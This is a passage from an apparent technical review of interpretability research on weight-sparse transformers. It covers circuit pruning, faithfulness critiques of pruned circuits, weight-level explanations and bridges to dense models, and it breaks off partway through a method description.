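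The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two next tokens in Python code. The examples come in pairs of prompts with opposite correct answers. In one task, the model must end a string with a single or double quote to match the one that opened it. In another, it must close a list with `]` or `]]`, depending on whether the list is inside another list. In a third, it must follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable is a set and with `+=` if it is a string.

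Each node is one of the architecture's smallest units: a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single residual channel at the point where a layer reads it or writes to it. An attention channel is one entry in the query, key or value, the three short vectors that an attention head computes at each position. The dot product of one position's query with an earlier position's key determines how strongly the first position attends to the second. The value is the information that the head copies.

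An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit is one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel, which makes three nodes and two edges. Gao and colleagues summarise a model by the geometric mean of its edge counts across tasks, so that one huge circuit doesn't dominate. For example, circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 edges and an ordinary average of 505.

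### How the search works

The pruning algorithm gives each node i a mask value τᵢ between −1 and 1. A step function H turns this into a switch, with H(τᵢ) equal to 1 if τᵢ is positive and 0 if it is negative. The rest of the model then receives

H(τᵢ) · xᵢ + (1 − H(τᵢ)) · x̄ᵢ

where xᵢ is the node's activation on the current text and x̄ᵢ is its average over the pretraining data. A node with a positive mask value works as usual, and the algorithm mean-ablates every other node. The mask is the same for every prompt and every token position, so the circuit describes the whole task, while an attribution graph describes only one prompt.

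The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the mask values to minimise

task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

The task loss is the pruned model's average next-token loss on the task. The constant c is the penalty for each node kept. The team starts tuning at c = 0.0001, where keeping a node is worthwhile only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.0001.

As with JumpReLU's thresholds, gradient descent needs an approximation to adjust the mask values. The algorithm runs the model with the real step function, but calculates a surrogate gradient, as if the function were a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. If switching a node back on would help, gradient descent raises its mask value a little at each training step until it becomes positive.

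After the search, the team adjusts the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15. At that loss, the circuit typically gives the correct token a probability of about 86%, since e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86. Guessing between the two tokens would give a loss of 0.69.

Pruned models are often far too confident or not confident enough, so Gao and colleagues also fit a scale and a shift to the models' final scores. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. The adjustment probably makes some circuits smaller, because they no longer need nodes that only set the right level of confidence.

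The results depend heavily on settings such as c and the learning rate, so an automatic tuner runs the pruning 256 times for each model and task, in 32 rounds of eight. The resulting circuits are much smaller than those found by ranking nodes with a gradient-based score. Some unnecessary nodes remain, so the smallest possible circuits may be smaller than those reported.

### Why the team ablates to an average

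A common alternative to mean ablation is activation patching, which replaces a node's activation with its value on the other prompt in the pair. Gao and colleagues found that patching made good scores easier to reach but gave unsatisfying circuits. For example, both prompts in a variable-type pair use the same variable name, so patching leaves information about the name intact at every node. Pruning can then remove the nodes that copy the name without hurting performance. Mean ablation removes that information, so the circuit has to include those nodes.

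A stricter test would replace the activation of each node outside the circuit with values it takes on random pretraining text. If those nodes don't matter, this should not hurt performance. In early experiments, the team found this test much harder to pass than mean ablation. They argue that mean ablation is still unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because unusual activations should hurt performance far more often than they help.

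### Circuits with 16 times fewer edges

The 16-fold difference in circuit size mentioned earlier, between a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss, is measured in edges. The team repeated the search for a range of target losses and found roughly the same gap at each.

Part of this gap comes from counting edges instead of nodes. If 20 neurons in a dense model read from 20 channels, they have 400 edges, because nearly every weight is nonzero. A sparse circuit that also has 40 nodes might have only 25 edges, so it would count as 16 times smaller. Having fewer edges does make the circuit easier to follow, but it doesn't mean that the sparse model performs the task with 16 times fewer neurons. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes and still usually found smaller circuits in sparse models, though it questions whether pruned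 circuits show what the original model does.

Circuits found by pruning can still be too large to draw on a page. Across sparse models of different sizes, Gao and colleagues plot average circuits of roughly 500 to 4,000 edges.

The search tests only whether a circuit is sufficient. To test whether it is also necessary, the team mean-ablated the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact. This severely damaged performance on the tasks, even though the circuits contain only a tiny fraction of the model's nodes. The rest of the model therefore cannot compensate well for losing them. Ablating larger and more accurate circuits did slightly more damage.

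The team then chose three circuits that looked simple and studied them by hand, spending about a day on each. They removed leftover nodes and tested their descriptions of the remaining ones by changing activations.

### Closing a string

In the string-closing task, the model should continue `print("hello` with `")` and `print('hello` with `')`. The opening bracket and quote form a single token, as do the closing quote and bracket. The circuit has to locate the opening token, classify its quote as single or double, and carry that information to the last position.

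It begins with two residual channels, one for single quotes and one for double quotes. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects single quotes and another detects double quotes. Together they produce two new signals, each in its own residual channel:

- The quote detector is positive for both kinds of quote.
- The quote-type classifier is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes.

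An attention head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key and the quote-type classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the token with the largest key, which is the opening quote. It then copies the classifier's value to the last position. The model predicts `")` if that value is positive and `')` if it is negative.

The table shows how the circuit processes both prompts. The signs match Gao and colleagues' description, but the sizes are invented. Each signal is 1 or −1 at the opening quote and 0 elsewhere, and the query is 4.

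| Step | `print("hello` | `print('hello` |
|---|---|---|
| Active neuron | Double-quote detector | Single-quote detector |
| Quote detector at the opening quote (key) | 1 | 1 |
| Quote-type classifier at the opening quote (value) | 1 | −1 |
| Attention scores for the three tokens | 0, 4, 0 | 0, 4, 0 |
| Attention weights | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 |
| Value copied to the last token | 0.96 | −0.96 |
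| Prediction | `")` | `')` |

The two prompts have identical attention weights because the key doesn't depend on the type of quote. Only the value differs, and its sign determines the answer. The word "hello" has no effect on the choice.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| First MLP layer | 2 channels read, 2 neurons, 2 channels written | 2 into the neurons, 4 out of them |
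| Attention head | 2 channels read, 1 query, 1 key, 1 value, 1 channel written | 1 into the key, 1 into the value, 1 out of the value |

The channels for the quote detector and the classifier each count twice, once where the MLP layer writes to them and once where the attention head reads them. The query has no incoming edge because it is constant.

Treating the query as constant is a simplification. Fixing it at one value for all pretraining text raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The query's variation therefore accounts for a little under a fifth of its effect on ordinary code. The team considers this small and says it is confident that the circuit describes how the model closes strings in this task.

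Some nodes keep their meaning outside the task. In ordinary code, the channel that receives the copied value is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings, and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose this node as a good example and say others are less clean.

### Counting brackets by averaging

The bracket-counting circuit comes from a different model, which has attention sinks. It has three steps:

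1. The starting vector of the token `[` activates three residual channels. A value channel in a layer-2 attention head adds them up, so it is active at every opening bracket.
2. This head's query is close to zero, so it attends equally to every token so far. Its output is therefore the average of the bracket signal over the whole context. The model writes this average to a single residual channel, where it stands for nesting depth.
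3. A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. A strong attention sink keeps its output near zero until the depth is high enough. It then writes a signal that makes the model predict `]]`.

The circuit measures what fraction of the tokens are opening brackets, rather than counting brackets. This works as long as the contexts have similar lengths and no stray brackets, which suggests that changing the length or adding stray brackets could make the model fail.

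The table shows both, again with invented numbers. The attention score is 140 times the average, the sink's constant is 10, and the second head can attend to only one position. The attention weight on that position is then e^score / (e^10 + e^score), and the model predicts `]]` when this weight is above one half.

| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Score | Attention weight | Prediction |
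|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 7 | 0.05 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 14 | 0.98 | `]]` |
| Flat list after a stray bracket | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | 11.2 | 0.77 | `]]` (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 7 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |

The sink turns a twofold difference in the average into a nearly all-or-nothing output. But the long nested list has the same average as the short flat one, so the second head can't distinguish them.

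Both failures occur in the real model. Gao and colleagues put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` above a flat list, and the model closed the list with `]]`. When they gave it increasingly long nested lists, the activation of the depth channel fell, and the model eventually gave `]` a higher probability than `]]`. The string-closing circuit should be less vulnerable to long contexts, because averaging over more tokens can shrink the copied value but doesn't by itself change its sign.

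These tests are stronger evidence than a low task loss because the researchers predicted the failures from the circuit, and the long-list failure appeared in the complete, unablated model. They would be unlikely to predict that failure from a circuit that pruning had pieced together from unrelated parts.

Dense models of similar capability also fail on long lists, which Gao and colleagues take to mean that the failure isn't specific to weight-sparse models. The shared failure may mean that dense models also average over the context, but a small model could lose track of a long list for other reasons.

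### What the bracket diagram leaves out

The team had to simplify the bracket circuit by hand to reduce it to 7 nodes and 4 edges. In the original model, attention in layer 3 also writes to the depth channel and seems to amplify what layer 2 wrote, and a final MLP layer processes the signal for `]]`. The team removed both parts and scaled up the remaining activations to compensate.

Rescaling like this could hide superposition, because a part that looks redundant on the task might do something else on other text. To check, the team replaced layer 3's contribution to the depth channel with a linear function of layer 2's. This raised the pretraining loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. Layer 3's contribution is therefore mostly, but not completely, redundant.

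The depth channel also shows that a node can be understandable even if it takes more than two values. It has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. To see how common such nodes are, the team restricted every node in their circuits to two values, chosen separately for each node. The circuits often still worked, but the average task loss rose from 0.15 to between roughly 0.25 and 0.5, depending on the model. A full explanation of many circuits therefore has to cover how active a node is as well as when it is active.

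The restriction generally did less damage in models with more nonzero weights, although those models have larger circuits. The exact values of nodes may therefore matter more in models with fewer edges to follow.

### Tracking a variable's type

The third circuit is harder to explain. A function starts by setting a variable called `current` to either `set()` or an empty string. Several lines later, `current` appears again, and the model has to predict whether `.add` or `+=` comes next.

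Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the first `current` can't hold information about the value that comes after it. The model seems to get around this in two steps. A head in layer 4 copies the name `current` to the token for the value, `set()` or `""`. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query, which matches the key at the value token because that token now carries the name. The head then copies the type from there to the last position.

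This account covers four pairs of query and key channels and three value channels. Gao and colleagues inferred it by inspecting the circuit, and say only that they believe the model works this way. They give the circuit as an example of one that hasn't separated into a few individually readable parts. OpenAI calls such explanations partial, but says they still predict the model's behaviour. The variable always has the same name in this version of the task, so we can't tell from the circuit whether the same channels would handle other names.

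OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* provides the weights of the model that contains the bracket and variable-type circuits, so other researchers can check the details.

### Reading circuits without a task

Gao and colleagues emphasise in their announcement of the paper that their circuits are global, meaning that they don't depend on a particular input. But researchers must choose a task before pruning, so they can find only circuits for behaviours they already thought to test. A more ambitious goal is to label the nodes first and then discover circuits by following their edges.

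How practical this is depends on how many edges each node has in the whole model, including edges the task doesn't use. The team counted these edges for the main parts of the three circuits.

| Circuit | Parts counted | All edges of those parts | Edges per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| String closing | 2 neurons, 1 query-key pair, 1 value channel | 41 | 10 |
| Bracket counting | 6 channels | 283 | 47 |
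| Variable type | 4 query-key pairs, 3 value channels | 100 | 14 |

For string closing, 9 of the 41 edges belong to the circuit. A researcher starting from one of its neurons would have to rule out the other 32 edges, which is feasible by hand. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without any data from the task.

The bracket circuit would be much harder to find this way. Its 283 edges cover only the simplified version. The team left out other parts, including 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, whose 1,217 edges bring the total to 1,500. A researcher without the task would have no obvious reason to ignore these parts, and the team thinks progress would be difficult. The variable-type circuit has only 100 edges, but the team says it may also be difficult to find. Its parts are harder to describe individually, so knowing what they connect to helps less.

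Reading a model this way also requires most nodes to have a recognisable meaning. Gao and colleagues describe randomly chosen nodes as only somewhat interpretable, and say that in more complex tasks a concept is often still spread over several nodes that also do other things. Another option is to start from the edges. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that many individual nonzero weights in one of these models can be explained without choosing a task.

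## Whether pruned circuits and single weights mean what they seem to mean

Pruning switches off almost every node outside the circuit that performs the task. The remaining nodes then receive unusual inputs, so they may do something they never do in the full model. Jacob Drori checked for this problem in the February 2026 replication mentioned earlier.

### Readable circuits for pronouns and punctuation

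Drori trained weight-sparse models on SimpleStories, a dataset of short, simple stories, and pruned them on three tasks:

- After "when Leo was at the store,", the model has to choose "he" or "she" to match the name.
- After "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", it has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name.
- At the end of a sentence, it has to choose a question mark or a full stop.

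On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss, as Gao and colleagues had found. For punctuation, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller than for pronouns.

The circuits also looked readable. In one circuit for "him" and "her", an attention head attends most to early tokens, so it mainly copies information about the first name. It writes to a node that is positive when that name is female, and the node makes "him" less likely. But this description comes from activations in the pruned model, and Drori found that pruned models often did not match the originals.

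### Where the circuit and the full model disagree

Pruning can find a circuit for a task that the model doesn't perform. Drori changed the first task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Ordinary stories wouldn't teach a model to continue "when Leo was at the store," with "is". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a task loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the nonsense answer.

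The circuit for the real pronoun task reached a similar loss with only about 10 nodes, which Drori finds somewhat reassuring. The nonsense circuit probably uses a real signal for the name's gender and connects it to the wrong words. But anyone who judged the circuit by size and loss alone would conclude the model had learned the nonsense rule.

The number of possible circuits helps explain this result. A model with only 1,000 nodes has about 10⁵⁷ possible sets of 30 nodes, so a good search can find combinations that training never produced. Drori points to earlier work in which similar searches found circuits that did well on image tasks in networks with random weights.

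Another pruned circuit, the one for "he" and "she", leaves out an important step. In the full model, one attention head gets the name's gender by attending strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit includes this head's value channels but none of its queries or keys, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because those value channels are strongly active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere. The circuit has the right head and the right information, but its head averages over the whole prompt instead of attending mainly to the name.

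Some nodes also changed their meaning after pruning. In one pruned circuit for "him" and "her", a node's value at the last token showed whether the first name was female, but in the full model its value there didn't depend on the first name at all. A node in a punctuation circuit separated questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. A third node changed less. It was negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the original, so it may have distinguished the two in much the same way, with its values shifted.

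Pruning can give a node a new role by removing some of its inputs. Suppose a node adds two signals. The first is 1 when the first name is female and −1 when it is male, and the second is always its negative. The signals cancel in the full model, so the node is always 0. If pruning removes the second signal, the node becomes a perfect detector of the first name's gender.

### Circuits that fail on same-gender prompts

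In the last test, Drori checked whether a circuit generalises in the same way as the full model. In all the "him" and "her" prompts used for pruning, the two names had opposite genders, so either matching the first name's gender or choosing the opposite of the second's gives the right answer. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender.

| Names in the prompt | Correct | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
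|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him | him |
| Mia, Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo, Samuel | him | him | her |
| Mia, Rita | her | her | him |

The full model, which had 3,072 channels, was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must rely mainly on the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts and data orderings, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun on same-gender prompts, which suggests they had isolated the rule about the second name.

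The full model may also use that rule to a small extent, which would help explain why it does worse when the names have the same gender. In that case pruning would have found a real part of the model, but not the part that usually decides the answer. Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data should rule out such circuits, but only a researcher who had already thought of the second rule would know to add them. Because results vary between runs, a researcher who prunes only once could get either kind of circuit.

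### The normalisation loophole

Part of the problem comes from the last normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream just before the model makes its prediction. Pruning removes most of what the model writes to the residual stream, so the vector that reaches this step is smaller than usual, and the step enlarges what is left.

This can matter a lot. Suppose a residual stream has two channels, and the first favours the correct answer. Ten nodes each write 0.3 to the first channel, while other parts of the model write 4 to the second. Pruning keeps one of the ten nodes and sets everything else to zero. Normalisation divides each vector by its root-mean-square size.

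| Model | Before normalisation | Divided by | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | (3, 4) | 3.54 | (0.85, 1.13) |
| Pruned to one node | (0.3, 0) | 0.21 | (1.41, 0) |
| Pruned, with the original scale | (0.3, 0) | 3.54 | (0.08, 0) |

The single node supplies a tenth of the original signal, but after normalisation the signal is stronger than in the full model. A circuit can therefore reach a low loss while leaving out most of the nodes that normally produce the answer. Normalisation could also amplify the weak signal in the pronoun circuit described above, where uniform attention over ten tokens would copy only a tenth of the name's signal.

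Drori closed the loophole by recording the full model's scaling factors on each batch of text and using them in the pruned model, as in the last row of the table. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Drori thinks researchers should always prune this way, but the method didn't make the circuits reliably faithful. For the "him" and "her" task, circuits from the model with 3,072 channels generalised better to same-gender prompts, while those from a model with 1,024 channels generalised worse. Each set of 100 runs shared one choice of pruning settings, so the difference may come from luck in that choice.

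### Do the objections apply to the original circuits?

These results are about pruning, and Drori says they don't count against training models with sparse weights. They also don't apply directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published, because Drori used zero ablation and Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Drori chose zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss, but later suspected that this choice was a mistake. Mean ablation may have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits needed about 100 nodes even for choosing "he" or "she".

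Zero ablation looked like an improvement on a plot of circuit size against task loss, but the smaller circuits may have explained the model less well. It is also unclear whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits than dense ones if pruning had to produce faithful circuits. Drori proposes repeating the comparison once there is a good measure of faithfulness.

Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation is an imperfect test, but they expect unusual activations to hurt a circuit far more often than they help it. That is plausible for a random set of ablations, but pruning searches for a set that gives a low loss, so it can find the rare sets that help, as it did in the nonsense task.

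Their necessity test, which ablated only the circuit's nodes, partly answers the objection. It shows that the full model depends on those nodes, but a circuit can contain the right nodes and still misrepresent what they do. The pronoun circuit without an attention pattern would probably pass this test. The bracket-counting circuit has better support because it correctly predicted that the full, unablated model would fail on long lists.

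Gao and colleagues think researchers will need some version of causal scrubbing, a method Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, to be fully confident in an explanation of a circuit. The method includes the stricter test described earlier, which gives nodes outside the circuit values from random text. It also requires that performance stay the same when one value of a node is swapped for another that the explanation treats as having the same meaning. The circuits from Gao and colleagues don't fully meet this standard, and Drori suspects it may be too strict.

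A commenter on Drori's post suggested a test between these extremes, which is to ablate random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or to search for the subset that does the most damage. Ablating all the outside nodes at once can hide ones that matter, because their effects may cancel. The commenter works on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler components, and had seen similar problems when pruning graphs of those components.

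Suppose the model is right when a certain sum is positive. The circuit contributes 1, and two outside nodes contribute 3 and −3.

| Outside nodes ablated | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 3 − 3 = 1 | Right |
| Both | 1 | Right |
| Only the node contributing −3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | Right |
| Only the node contributing 3 | 1 − 3 = −2 | Wrong |

The circuit passes the usual test, which covers only the second row. If each outside node has an even chance of being ablated, the circuit fails a quarter of the time, and an adversarial search would pick the last row. The commenter adds that this kind of test removes the need to freeze the normalisation. However, a search that could choose a different subset for every prompt might break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so the commenter's group requires the search to use the same subset for a whole batch.

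Even this test needs some judgement, because the circuit may still describe the steps that produce the answer when the model really does rely on two outside nodes to cancel each other. Drori ran into a similar difficulty with another measure, the number of circuit nodes among the 20 nodes whose removal did the most damage. Every circuit scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes were active on most text in no recognisable pattern, so they may only have kept later layers' inputs within their normal range.

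### Comparing circuits from two models

Choices in the analysis can also determine whether two models seem to share a circuit. Yang Sheng and Jie Fu studied this in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (July 2026). They trained transformers with 416 million weights to predict the next step of simple logical proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

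For example, given proofs of p and q, the model has to prove "p and q" by combining them. In a harder task, it has to prove "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r, so it must combine the first two proofs and then choose the left side of the "or". The researchers wrote the generator, so they know which rules each proof requires and can study circuits without having to guess what the task involves.

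They compared a dense model with one that had 75% of its weights set to zero, listing the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 0.666, roughly equivalent to sharing eight of the ten heads. This looks like good evidence that the two models use the same heads.

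But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by head number. If 50 heads tie for first place in each model, this rule puts the same ten on both lists, whatever those heads do. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, leaving the circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head on average.

Low overlap between heads doesn't show that the models work differently, because two heads in the same layer can swap places without affecting what the model computes. Separately trained models can therefore use the same method with differently numbered heads. Comparing groups of connections, defined mainly by their layer and the types of component they join, avoids this problem. At one level of sparsity, the groups' overlap was 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 expected from a random baseline that accounted for their scores. At the other three levels,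 the overlap was somewhat above the baseline.

Repeating the extraction on one model gave more consistent results, though part of the agreement would be expected by chance. In the 75%-sparse model, the top ten groups from two extractions had an overlap of about 0.8, but random choices from the same candidates would have given about 0.75 to 0.77. The two extractions' rankings of the groups agreed much better than chance.

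The loss limit also affected how models ranked by circuit size. Among models with three different training histories, one had the largest circuits at a loss limit of 0.04, and another had the largest at every limit from 0.08 up. A comparison at a single limit can therefore give an unrepresentative ranking. Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing sparse and dense models over a range of limits.

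Some of the extracted nodes have the role that the circuits suggest. Sheng and Fu mean-ablated the nodes that appeared in the circuit for a combined task but not in the circuits for the rules it combines. In a 75%-sparse model, this lowered accuracy on all five combined tasks, from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5% or above. In other models, the ablation sometimes made no difference to a combined task.

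The findings may not carry over to much sparser models. The sparsest models in the study had 10% of their weights nonzero, compared with 1% or 0.1% in those of Gao and colleagues. The circuits were also large. In one set of experiments, the kind of circuit most similar to those of Gao and colleagues kept about a quarter of the candidate nodes on average, or roughly 42,000. But the study's recommendations to report how the circuit was extracted, how ties were broken and how much overlap to expect by chance apply to any circuit study.

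### When a single weight matters

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, also in July 2026, avoided the problems of large-scale ablation by removing one weight at a time. This leaves the rest of the model working almost normally and doesn't require choosing a task first. They asked which tokens a weight matters for, and whether a short description can predict those tokens.

For each weight, they compared the model's predictions with and without it across a body of text. They gave a language model the passages where the predictions changed most, and it wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as small computer programs. One such program returns true whenever the current token is "import" or "from".

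To test a description, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except on the tokens where the description applies. Let L₀ be the original loss, L_removed the loss without the weight, and L_inside the loss when the weight is present only on the described tokens. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_inside − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀)

A recovery of 1 means that the weight matters only on the described tokens, or that its effects elsewhere cancel out. The inverse score uses the same formula, but with the weight present everywhere except on those tokens. A description's overall score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse score, so a good description needs a high recovery and a low inverse score. A weight passes if its best description scores at least 0.75.

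The table shows two of the paper's examples. The first weight comes from a sparse model that Gao and colleagues trained, and the second from Pythia-70M, a small dense model.

| | Sparse model | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens described | "import" or "from" | Commas, full stops, quotation marks, backslashes, opening braces |
| Change in loss without the weight | 0.00042 | 0.000033 |
| Change left with the weight on described tokens only | 0 | 0.000007 |
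| Change left with the weight on all other tokens | 0.00042 | 0.000027 |
| Recovery | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Inverse | 0 | 0.19 |
| Score | 1.00 | 0.79 |

A description that applies to every token would get a perfect score without explaining anything, so the researchers reject any that covers more than half the text. This limit should also keep the scores of random descriptions to about 0.5 at most. For example, a description that picks out a random 30% of tokens should recover about 30% of the effect, and its inverse about 70%, for a score of 0.3.

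### How many weights pass

The dense weight in the table also passes, with a rather miscellaneous list of punctuation as its description. When a language model writes 100 descriptions, one may fit a particular text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested each weight's best description on new text. In their strictest test, which used ten new samples, a weight passed only if its average score was at least 0.75 and its scores were consistent enough to rule out luck.

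| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are percentages of the nonzero weights sampled from each model's MLP layers. The study's workshop version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which matches the results on one new sample. The later paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns. The strict rates are the safest to quote because they depend least on which text the researchers used.

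The strict test lowers every rate, but it lowers the dense models' rates proportionally more. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model's rate is about twice the dense model's on one new sample and about six times the dense model's on the strict test. In the sparse models, about 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted across samples of text, compared with 47% in Pythia-70M.

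The percentages depend on the procedure. Changing the language model that wrote the descriptions moved the four models' rates by up to 30 percentage points, though their ranking did not change. Weights with larger effects were also more likely to pass. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the strict test. Dense models had few weights with effects that large, which may explain part of the gap between sparse and dense models.

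Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation. This majority includes the weights at zero, which make up about 98 or 99% of the total and have no effect on any text. At least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test.

### What a description of a weight leaves out

Some weights fail because their descriptions are too simple. Most descriptions test a single token, and few use tokens more than two or three positions away. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. Descriptions based only on the current token scored −0.98 at best, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. When descriptions could use tokens up to eight positions back, the best score rose to 0.83. Other weights may depend on meaning or on longer stretches of text,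 which these small programs can't easily capture.

A neuron's input weights can also reveal details that a label for the neuron leaves out. One neuron in Drori's sparse model is active on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced", so it might be labeled "speech verbs". Of its 86 input weights, the researchers examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six raise its activation on verbs of speech, three lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed", and others respond to punctuation or to particular words. However, not all of the 20 descriptions passed the test, and the effects of the other 66 weights were too small to study.

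Even a perfect score shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation. When it matters may also depend partly on its input channel. If a channel is zero except on "import" and "from", every weight applied to it can matter only on those tokens, regardless of what the receiving neuron does. Two weights that have the same effect can also both look unimportant, because removing either one may change very little.

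## Using weight sparsity to explain ordinary dense models

Nearly all the language models people use are dense, and that is unlikely to change because sparse training takes much more compute. Researchers can learn little about dense models from a readable circuit in a small weight-sparse model unless they can connect the two. Gao and colleagues found that the tokens their sparse models predict poorly are largely the ones dense models predict poorly too, but two models can make the same mistakes for different reasons. Researchers have also tried to connect them more directly, either by linking a sparse model to a dense one or by looking for sparse structure in the dense model itself.

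### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues train a weight-sparse model alongside a dense model that is already trained. A bridge connects the two models' residual streams before each sublayer (attention or MLP). Its encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, using a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest values. Its decoder is a linear map that translates them back. A bridge is therefore like an SAE whose features are the sparse model's residual channels.

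Write hᵢᵈ and hᵢˢ for the dense and sparse residual streams before sublayer i, fᵢ for the encoder and gᵢ for the decoder. The sparse model still learns to predict the next token, but training adds three more losses. The first makes the translations accurate:

Σ NMSE(fᵢ(hᵢᵈ), hᵢˢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(hᵢˢ), hᵢᵈ)

where NMSE is a normalised squared error. The other two use hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other. Let yᵈ be the dense model's prediction, and let Sᵢ and Dᵢ stand for everything from sublayer i to the output in the sparse and dense models. The losses are

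dense to sparse: Σ KL(yᵈ ‖ Sᵢ(fᵢ(hᵢᵈ)))

sparse to dense: Σ KL(yᵈ ‖ Dᵢ(gᵢ(hᵢˢ)))

Both losses are low only if the hybrid runs predict the same next tokens as the dense model. They can reveal errors that barely affect the first loss, just as KL can for a transcoder with a low FVU.

Ideally, the two models would be interchangeable at every sublayer. A 4-layer model has 8 sublayers, so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to choose a sparse or dense version of each. Only 14 of these switch between the models exactly once. The number of combinations doubles with every extra sublayer, so Gao and colleagues train only on single switches and treat them as a first-order approximation to the full set. They therefore never directly test during training whether a dense layer works between two sparse ones.

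### Steering the dense model through a bridge

Bridges let researchers make an edit in the sparse model, where they know what a channel means, and apply it to the dense one. They record the channel's activation on two prompts, such as one with a double-quoted string and one with a single-quoted string. At each token t, they then add this vector to the dense model's activations:

s · (x′(t) − x(t)) · r · w

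x(t) is the channel's activation on the current prompt, and x′(t) is its activation on the other prompt. The vector w is the channel's direction in the dense model, taken from the bridge, and r corrects for the different scales of the two residual streams. The steering strength s ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full difference).

The team tried this on two tasks with a 4-layer dense model, and trained a separate 4-layer sparse model for each task. The sparse model for the first task had a string-closing circuit much like the one described earlier. They gave the dense model a double-quoted string and steered the channel for quote type towards its single-quote value. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

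In the second task, the model should write a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. One sparse channel is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, which should all end in a colon. Steering this channel on a `return True` prompt made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than for quotes. Gao and colleagues suggest that the edit changed only part of what the dense model represents about the line.

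Two channels in one very small model are weak evidence, especially since the researchers picked both by hand for their importance and apparent meaning. Some of the success also follows from the sparse-to-dense loss, which trains the decoder to produce activations that the dense model can use. The decoder must therefore represent the quote type in a form that later dense layers respond to. The tests show that the bridge found a useful direction in the dense model, but not that the dense model computes the quote type in the same steps as the sparse one.

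### Factorising a dense model's own weights

A second approach does without a separate sparse model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a trained weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from some inputs and writes to some outputs. For example, if three inputs connect to the same three outputs with equal weights, W needs nine connections. A single unit that adds the inputs and writes the sum to each output needs only six. Unlike transcoder features, these units have no activation function, so they don't switch off on tokens where they are irrelevant.

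To find A and B, the method minimises

E‖hW − hAB‖²

where h is an input vector from a small sample of text, and A and B together may have at most K nonzero entries. An exact solution would take far too long to compute, so Yan and colleagues use an approximate method from model compression:

1. Hold B fixed and solve for A by least squares.
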